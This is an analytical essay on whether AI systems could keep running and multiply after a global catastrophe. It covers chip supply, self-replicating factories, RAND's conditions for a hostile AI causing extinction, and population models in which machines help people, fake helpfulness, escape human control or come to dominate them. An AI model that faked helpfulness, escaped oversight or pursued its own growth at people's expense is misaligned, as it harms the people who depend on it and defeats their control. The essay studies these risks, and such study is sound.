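The starting number of machines, N₀, depends on the disaster. A solar storm would probably leave most chips intact, because it does its damage through long power lines. A storm in March 1989 shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for around nine hours. A much stronger storm could destroy large transformers, which often take more than a year to replace even when factories are working normally. Most computers would lose power but be undamaged, and people could restart them years later. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might keep running if it disconnected from the grid in time.

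The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere threatens electronics more directly. The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can induce damaging voltages in cables and equipment, while a slower part affects power lines much as a solar storm does. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. No one has tested the effect of such an explosion on a modern data centre. Equipment that was unplugged or inside a metal enclosure would have a better chance of surviving, so the most likely survivors include spares in shielded storage and military computers built to withstand a pulse.

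In a nuclear war, blast and fire would destroy computers as readily as people, but fallout would do less damage to computers. Without medical care, a radiation dose of about four or five grays kills roughly half of the people exposed to it, while many ordinary chips can tolerate ten times as much. Data centres that still had power might therefore keep running where technicians could not safely go.

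### What it takes to make a replacement

To stop the decline, something would have to make new chips. If it made enough each year to replace a fraction b of the stock, the formula would become N₀(1 − a + b)^t, and the population would grow only if b were greater than a. At a 9 percent failure rate, growth would require more than nine new chips a year for every hundred in use.

Making even nine chips requires a full-sized factory. An advanced chip plant costs around 20 billion dollars and takes several years to build. Each silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand steps there over about three months. The most advanced plants print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Most of the best processors come from Taiwan, and much of the fast memory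 comes from South Korea. The silicon must be almost perfectly pure, and manufacturers melt it in crucibles lined with quartz that comes largely from one small town in North Carolina.

A pandemic could stop chip production without damaging any factories, by killing the people who service the lithography machines, purify the gases or sail the ships. Stocks of materials would let some plants run for a while, but they also need constant electricity and very clean water, and a short interruption can ruin the wafers inside.

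Machines could make do with older chip designs. The V100 can be made without extreme ultraviolet light, and a cluster of 128 of them can run a fairly large language model. But Cao and colleagues' figures imply that running a model with 70 billion parameters on V100s uses about 40 times as much electricity per word as on a current system. A V100, which has 21 billion transistors, is also still far beyond what a workshop can produce. In 2021 the hobbyist Sam Zeloof made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage, using a lot of salvaged equipment.

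### Factories that copy themselves

Von Neumann's self-copying machine avoided these difficulties because it found its parts lying around, but a real one would have to make them. Closure is the engineering term for the share of its own parts and materials that a self-reproducing factory can produce. A factory with complete closure needs only raw materials and energy from outside.

The NASA study of a lunar factory that Farmer and Belin cited took place in the summer of 1980 at the University of Santa Clara in California. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the results as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The factory's 100 tons of starting equipment, or "seed", would mine lunar soil, make parts and assemble more machinery. Freitas (1981) argued that existing automation technology made the design feasible, and discussed whether the factory could extract enough of each material it needed.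 A factory has qualitative closure if it can make every kind of material it needs, and quantitative closure if it can make enough of each. Proving that the factory could also make all its parts would require listing every screw, washer and spring in it. The NASA group instead argued more generally that simple machines could make the parts.

NASA's *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) still included a role for people. Its abstract describes the factory as automated but "remotely controlled", although it also covers automated maintenance and repair.

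Incomplete closure limits how many copies a factory can make. If the seed has mass M and closure C, each copy needs M(1 − C) of imported parts, so a stockpile of mass S is enough for this many copies:

n = S ÷ [M(1 − C)]

A 100-ton seed factory with 96 percent closure, meaning it can make 96 percent of its own mass, needs 4 tons of stored parts for each copy, so a 40-ton stock is enough for ten copies. At 99 percent closure, the same stock is enough for 40. Growth stops when the stock runs out. Closure by mass can be misleading, though, because the parts that are hardest to make are often very light. A factory that could make everything except its control chips might have over 99.9 percent closure by mass and still be unable to copy itself without a supply of chips. A few crates of chips could keep it going for a long time, so the stock left over from before a catastrophe might matter more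 than its size suggests.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, studies closure by starting with an entire economy, which already makes nearly everything it uses, and asking what would happen if machines did all the work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses American government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applies von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such a system can expand by reinvesting its output. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Raising the cost of robots and chips tenfold makes little difference, because they are a small part of total output.

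Binder's result suggests that a self-sustaining machine economy is possible in principle, but at the scale of a large country. It provides little evidence on whether a damaged piece of that economy could sustain itself. His tables measure how much steel or machinery an industry normally needs, on the assumption that all 402 industries are there to supply it. If a war destroyed the chip plants, output from the other industries could not simply replace the missing chips.

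### What robots can do now

Binder argues that the main obstacle to robot labour is control, because the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and remotely operated submersibles to build structures underwater. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but somebody had to program each movement in advance. AI is starting to provide this control. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and language models can operate robot arms and fly drones.

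Repairing a data centre is harder for a robot than folding laundry, mainly because the faults vary so much. Robots have swapped cartridges in tape libraries for decades, but engineers designed those libraries around the robots, with every cartridge the same shape and in a known place. A robot replacing an accelerator in an ordinary server room might have to pull out a heavy tray, disconnect cooling hoses and notice if one was cracked. It could work slowly, because a site with 100 accelerators would need less than one such replacement a month. Robots would also have to maintain their own motors and gears, or each other's.

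Better robots may come soon. Binder thinks an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely could also control a robot, although he wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to this. Unitree, a Chinese company, already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and he expects full-sized ones to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as cars. But this does not yet amount to robots that can keep a power station or a chip plant running for years.

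### RAND's condition

Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND reached a similar judgement after asking whether a hostile AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate. In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things such an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The team concluded that the plan would fail if any of the four were missing.

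The last requirement applies even to machines that are not trying to harm people. An AI that released a disease would have to survive long enough for it to reach isolated communities, and machines that displaced people gradually would have to survive even longer. According to the full RAND study, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. RAND still did not rule out extinction through disease, because a future AI might have capable robots.

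The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control without killing many people. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million inhabitants. The AI could then keep people alive to maintain its hardware until it no longer needed them. This is a good objection to RAND's focus on rapid extinction, but it is less relevant after a pandemic or a nuclear war, because the people the machines needed might already be dead or out of reach.

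### Automation before the catastrophe

All of this evidence describes current machines. The objection that machines would break down without people gets weaker with each kind of maintenance that companies automate before a catastrophe. Companies have good commercial reasons to do this even if they don't intend their machines to outlive them, since repairs take time and skilled staff are expensive.

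Robots that could swap parts inside a data centre would let machines use their spares and salvage broken servers, which might keep them running for decades instead of a few years. But this would help little unless robots could also maintain the power supply and cooling, because a single failure in either can stop a whole site. A good automated workshop could make pumps, motors and cables. Robots would then need to be able to repair and build other robots, because otherwise the maintenance robots would gradually break down too.

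Chip production is probably the last step and the most important one. Without it, even perfect maintenance only slows the decline. Binder argues that a few tasks that resist automation would not hold back a growing economy much, because people freed from other work could do them. If one task in twenty still needed humans, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That argument could fail after a catastrophe. If the remaining task were servicing lithography machines and the people who knew how to do it had died, an economy that was 95 percent automated would stop making chips.

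The timing of the catastrophe would therefore matter a lot. Binder estimates that even if sufficiently capable AI arrived today, the economy would take several years to double its production, because it would first have to build the robots and the machine tools to make them. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year within a few years. A disaster early in that period would leave machines with many factory designs but very few working factories. Ten years later, the same disaster might leave several regions where machines already made most of what they used, and the surviving machines in one region could rebuild another.

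## Models of human and AI populations under repeated shocks

Until machines can make and repair everything they use, their numbers will depend partly on how many people are left to help them. The number of survivors may also depend on what the machines do. Lo and Zhao's model, published in November 2026, tracks both populations as repeated shocks hit the AI population. It is probably the closest work to the question of who would displace whom. But the shocks never hit people directly, so the model needs some adapting before it can describe a global catastrophe.

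### Growth without human help

Each individual in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model, and can be thought of as a machine. Machines in the same lineage share a policy and pass it on. Each time step is one AI generation, which lasts three months to a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 of them. A shock hits every machine in the same generation, as might happen if they all relied on one power grid or shared a software fault.

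| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance of a shock in each AI generation |
| m | How many successors a machine leaves in a normal generation if it spends everything on replication |
| hA | How many successors it leaves after a shock without human help |
| hH | How many more it leaves after a shock if people restore it |
| c | The share of its resources that a machine gives up when it helps people |
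| s | The chance that people restore a machine that helped them (for one that did not, the chance is 1 − s) |

The parameter hA measures autonomous restoration, the ability of machines to recover from damage without human help. If people do nothing for the machines and the machines do nothing for people, the AI population's long-run growth rate per generation is:

growth rate = p log(hA) + (1 − p) log(m)

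The logarithms are there because growth compounds. A population that doubles and then halves is back where it started, and the logarithms of 2 and ½ add up to zero.

In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, p is 0.05 and m is 1.5. If each machine leaves 0.5 successors after a shock, the growth rate is 0.35, and the population typically grows by about 42 percent per generation, shocks included. If each machine leaves only 0.0003 successors, the rate is −0.020, and the population typically shrinks by about 2 percent per generation.

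The break-even value of hA is m^(−(1−p)/p), or about 1 in 2,200 in this example. On average there are 19 normal generations for each shock, and a machine population that grows by half in each of them becomes about 2,200 times larger. Machines could therefore lose 99.95 percent of their number in every shock without declining over the long run.

This makes autonomous restoration look easy, but only because m assumes that machines can already multiply between shocks. A program that copies itself onto a computer already in use does not add to the population, which counts computing power. Something has to supply half as many chips again in every generation. The break-even value changes enormously if it cannot:

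| Successors in a normal generation (m) | Successors needed after a shock to break even |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.00045 |
| 1.2 | 0.031 |
| 1.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.91 | 6.0 |

The last row is for machines that lose 9 percent of their number a year, have one-year generations and cannot make replacements. Each would have to leave six successors after a shock, which makes no sense if the shock destroys machines. The formula is therefore most useful when much of industry has survived or machines have rebuilt it.

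### Why selection can favour helping people

Butler expected dependence to make machines kind, but Lo and Zhao point out that dependence is not enough. Suppose one lineage of machines keeps a town's water running, so the town's engineers stay healthy and go on repairing machines. If the engineers repair every lineage's machines alike, the lineages that did nothing for the town benefit just as much without using any of their own resources to help, and the helpful lineage declines relative to them.

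The result changes if people prefer to restore the machines that helped them. A helpful machine leaves fewer successors in normal times, m(1 − c) instead of m, but is more likely to be restored after a shock, even if it does not help for that reason.

Suppose that p is again 0.05 and m is 1.5, and that helping uses a tenth of a machine's resources. Suppose also that machines cannot restore themselves after a shock, that people restore all the helpful ones and none of the others, and that each restored machine leaves one successor. A lineage that never helps grows fastest at first, but the first shock wipes it out. A lineage in which every machine helps has a growth rate of 0.285. The rate is slightly higher, at 0.302, when only half of them help, because faster growth between shocks more than makes up for losing half the lineage in each one.

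Lo and Zhao calculate the share of helpful behaviour that gives a lineage the highest growth rate. If people offer repairs but no other reward, it is:

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/(2s − 1)

The share is zero if the formula gives a negative number and one if it gives a number above one. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are common and helping takes few resources. The second is what the lineage loses by helping when people also restore machines that did not help. The third subtracts the value of the machines' own repairs, since insurance is worth less to a lineage that can restore itself.

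People could also reward helpful machines in normal times, perhaps with electricity. If the machines gain at least as much from the extra reward as they lose by helping, selection favours helping all the time, however rare shocks are. Survivors who controlled a dam would be in a good position to offer such a reward.

### When helping stops paying

Suppose that shocks come in 2 percent of generations and helping people still takes a tenth of a machine's resources. If human judgement is perfect and machines cannot restore themselves, 20 percent of machines help people. If machines can restore themselves a tenth as well as people can restore them, the share falls to about 10 percent. If they can do it about a fifth as well, the share falls to zero. Helping people therefore stops being an advantage before machines can match human repair, because the extra protection no longer makes up for the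 resources that helping takes.

Poor judgement about which machines to restore has a similar effect. With the same figures, even if machines cannot restore themselves, helping disappears unless people restore more than about 86 percent of helpful machines and fewer than 14 percent of the others. That may be difficult for a few engineers with a failing data centre and no record of what each program did.

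Lo and Zhao also let machines choose between helping people and investing in their own repair capacity. Selection favours whichever provides more protection for the same resources, and the switch between them is abrupt. In one simulation, people restored 95 percent of helpful machines and 5 percent of the rest, and helping used a tenth of a machine's resources. Machines stopped helping altogether once self-repair produced more than nine units of restoration for each unit spent. If a catastrophe cut human repair capacity to a tenth, that threshold would fall to 0.9 units.

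Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any improvement in technology. If the number of electricians is fixed, each machine gets less of their time as machines multiply, and the electricians' help becomes less worth paying for. A solar storm that disabled most machines but left the electricians alive would have the opposite effect.

These results depend on machines in one lineage behaving differently from each other, so that some have earned human help when the shock arrives. But copies of a model may well all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao examine this case in an appendix and find that a lineage does best by either always helping or never helping. In the example with 2 percent shocks and perfect judgement, their formula implies that helping stops being the better strategy once machines can restore themselves 0.6 percent as well as people can. This threshold is much lower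 than a fifth, and may be more realistic for a single program running at many sites.

People also have to keep making the effort to tell helpful machines from unhelpful ones. Anyone who doesn't bother may still benefit from the machines that other people's judgement has encouraged. In the model, careful people leave fewer descendants and careful judgement dies out, unless careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves and are common enough to begin with. The model treats carefulness as an inherited trait, which seems wrong for people, since they could make a rule and teach it to their children within a year. A small village might also keep most of the benefit of its own repairs, which would help careful judgement survive.

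Punishing unhelpful machines is an alternative, but survivors could overdo it. In an example without shocks, people misjudge a tenth of machines, and a machine leaves 10 percent fewer successors if it helps, 15 percent fewer if it fakes helpfulness and 20 percent fewer if it escapes human control. Real helpfulness is the best strategy only if the penalty for seeming unhelpful is between about 12 and 56 percent of a machine's successors. If the penalty is lighter, unhelpful machines leave more successors than helpful ones. If it is heavier, honest machines lose so many successors to mistaken punishment that faking becomes the better strategy.

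### Which population prevails

Some help from machines may not be enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao write the human growth rate per generation as:

human growth = γ + Λ × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

Here γ is the rate at which people would grow without AI, f is the helpful share, b is the benefit of helpful activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. The multiplier Λ rises with the number of machines per person. If f is below a required value, human growth turns negative once machines become numerous enough. That value is one half if b equals d and Λ has no upper limit.

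The weakest part of the model is probably d. Lo and Zhao assume that machines working for themselves harm people, but don't explain how. Even robots multiplying in an empty desert would count as harmful. The harm is an assumption, so the equation is not evidence that machines would take something people need.

If machines depend completely on people to restore them, they cannot drive the human population to zero. As people decline, they can repair less, so each shock destroys a larger share of the machines. The number of machines per person then falls, and the machines do less harm, until the human population starts to recover. The proof assumes a limit on how fast machines can shrink the human population. In a simulation of this case, the human population declined, the AI population collapsed, and then people recovered and the AI population began to grow again.

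This is only partly reassuring. The model treats population as a continuous quantity, so humans can recover from any fraction of their former numbers, however small. But a real population of a few dozen people might die out through bad luck or inbreeding, even if the machines that had caused the decline were about to fail.

When machines have enough autonomous restoration to keep growing without people, two opposite feedbacks become possible. A growing human population can offer machines more repairs, so machines have more reason to help people, and that help makes the population grow faster. A shrinking population offers fewer repairs, so machines help less. Lo and Zhao describe this as a race between rising helpfulness and rising numbers of machines.

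One simulation used machines that each left an average of half a successor after a shock if they had no human help. People correctly favoured helpful machines 98 percent of the time, and the required share of helpful machines was 32 percent. Two runs with identical starting conditions had opposite outcomes. In one, five shocks hit the machines during the first human generation, which held back their numbers while the human population grew. The helpful share passed 32 percent in the fourth generation, and the human population then grew without limit. In the other run there was only one early shock, so the machines multiplied faster and human growth turned negative before the helpful share had risen far enough. The human population then declined towards zero.

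In 52 percent of 1,000 random sequences of shocks, people prevailed within ten human generations, or 250 to 300 years. People were counted as prevailing only if the helpful share passed the required level within that time, so the other 48 percent of sequences did not necessarily end in extinction. The 52 percent figure depends on the assumed values, so it is not a forecast.

Lo and Zhao tested how much the assumed values matter by drawing 400,000 combinations of them from ranges they considered illustrative. When machines could not restore themselves and Λ had no limit, only 2.4 percent of the combinations produced as much help as people required. A reward in normal times worth 20 percent of a machine's output raised this to 36 percent. Nobody has measured the main quantities, and Lo and Zhao say no record exists of failures that match their definition of a shock, so the direction of each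 effect is more believable than the percentages.

### Other ways of coupling the two populations

An earlier approach starts with resources. Korinek's *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) treats people and artificially intelligent agents symmetrically and describes a "Malthusian race" between them, named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains that both kinds of agent absorb scarce resources and contribute to the economy, which could lead to great prosperity or an existential race. This is a better starting point for studying displacement than an assumed harm, because researchers have to specify which resource is scarce. After a collapse, electricity might be scarce in one valley and skilled labour in the next.

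*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes unverified AI activity as a predator on the economic surplus available to people. Agents use up resources on work that scores well but has little real value, and they leave hidden faults in the systems people rely on. Eventually many interconnected agents fail at once. In this account the growth of AI itself causes the shocks, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model the probability of a shock doesn't depend on the number of machines. If larger AI populations failed more often, the failures would partly limit their growth, but each failure might also do more damage to people who depended on them.

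The number of machines left after a shock could also matter because growth may depend on population size. In Lo and Zhao's basic equation, ten machines grow at the same rate as ten million. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models agents that collaborate, so their ability to carry out cyberattacks rises with the size of the group. Successful attacks bring in resources, while defences remove agents. Above a critical size, the population takes off even if no individual agent improves. By the same logic, a catastrophe that pushed a population below its critical size could send it into decline, even if each survivor were as capable as before. But the catastrophe might also weaken the defences, which would lower the critical size.

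*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) starts from mutualism, a biological relationship in which both species benefit. People supply AI with data, energy and maintenance, and AI supplies memory, prediction and physical work. The simulations track four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance (the institutions that monitor and restrain AI) and conflict. Human viability is an average level of well-being and resources, so the model does not include the number of people or machines.

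Chakraborty ran the simulation from a grid of 1,225 starting points, with different initial levels of AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent led to AI domination, and the rest led to a state that benefited neither side much. The outcome depended mostly on the initial level of AI development. Low and moderate levels usually led to coexistence, and high levels usually led to domination. The similarity between the 52.5 percent and Lo and Zhao's 52 percent is a coincidence, because theirs is a share of shock sequences, not starting points.

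Chakraborty also disturbed the system after it had settled down. With moderate governance, it recovered from shocks to trust, physical conditions or governance within 4.0 to 7.4 units of time, which can't be converted to years. Without governance, it also recovered quickly, but to a bad state with a lot of conflict. With very strict governance, it took 85 units to recover from a shock to governance itself. Survivors might therefore do better with several modest ways of restraining machines than with one strict authority that the catastrophe could destroy.

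The paper proves that the system returns to the same balance from any starting point if self-regulation, governance and the penalties for conflict outweigh the tendency of people and AI to reinforce each other. Under this condition, no temporary shock could have a permanent effect. The simulations must violate the condition, because they end in three different states. When the condition fails, a large enough shock could move the system from coexistence to domination, or the reverse, depending on whether it did more damage to AI or to the people and institutions restraining AI. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of a stylised model, not measurements of real societies.

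### A shock that hits people too

In Lo and Zhao's paired runs, shocks helped people because they slowed the machines without directly harming people. A pandemic or a nuclear war would also harm people directly, and adding human losses to the model shows how much this matters.

With the values behind the 52 percent result, the helpful share that selection favours is 0.481 − 0.469/N, where N is the size of the human population in the model's own units. The share passes the required 32 percent when N is about 2.9. If N reaches 4, the share is 36 percent, and in the original model people are then permanently safe because their growth can only raise it. A catastrophe that killed half of them would reduce N to 2 and the share to 25 percent, so their safety would no longer be assured, even if no machine had improved.

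The outcome would then depend on how many machines were lost. If nearly all were lost, the human population could grow at its normal rate for a while. At 1 percent a year, it would take about 38 years to get from 2 back to 2.9. In that time, a machine population with one-year generations and the growth rate of 0.35 calculated earlier would grow about half-a-million-fold, so even a very heavy loss of machines would give people little protection. However, if the machines could not make chips, their population would not grow at all.

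If half the people and half the machines were lost, the result would depend on the kind of repair the machines needed. One software patch can serve any number of machines, so software repair would depend on how many people were left to write patches, and a smaller human population would get less help from the machines in return. Replacing a cooling pump takes someone's time at one site. Each remaining machine would get as much of that time as before, so the share of machines that help people would stay the same. Physical repairs after a catastrophe would mostly be like the pump replacement, which is slightly better for the survivors.

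The result also depends on whether people can help at the moment the machines fail. The original model assumes that they are fully able to. If the same event left only half of them able to help, helping would stop being worthwhile at about a tenth of normal human repair capacity, instead of about a fifth. If only one in ten could help, the threshold would be 2 percent. These figures assume that every shock disables people to the same extent. If most shocks were ordinary outages and only one was a global catastrophe, selection would have shaped the machines' behaviour almost entirely around the outages.

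If machines changed mainly through selection, their behaviour just after a catastrophe would depend mostly on what people had selected for beforehand. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations after human control had ended, with 50 AI generations to each human one. The share of helpful machines eventually fell to between 20 and 48 percent, but the average stayed at 87 percent or more throughout the first human generation. The typical population took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to come close to its long-run share. However, much of the rest of the model assumes that machines adjust at once, and machines that could modify themselves directly might change much sooner.

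The result that completely dependent machines cannot drive people to zero also needs changing, because a disease or a war might do so without the machines. If a catastrophe left people unable to restore any machines, the next shock would eliminate the machines. Whether any remaining people recovered would then no longer depend on them. With a 5 percent chance of a shock in each AI generation, the chance of at least one shock within a human generation would be 72 percent if the machines had 25 generations in that time, and 99.8 percent if they had 120.

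People who had come to rely on AI would be in danger too. Lo and Zhao model this separately, with failures in which only people who can manage without AI have children. In normal times, these independent people have 30 percent fewer children. If AI fails in 1 percent of its generations, with 25 AI generations to each human one, selection favours independence in about 74 percent of people. If it fails in only 0.2 percent, the figure is about 16 percent. In reality, people learn such skills and can lose them. Reliable AI would give most people little reason to keep practising skills they didn't need, so when a catastrophe came, very few might still be able to run a water supply by hand.
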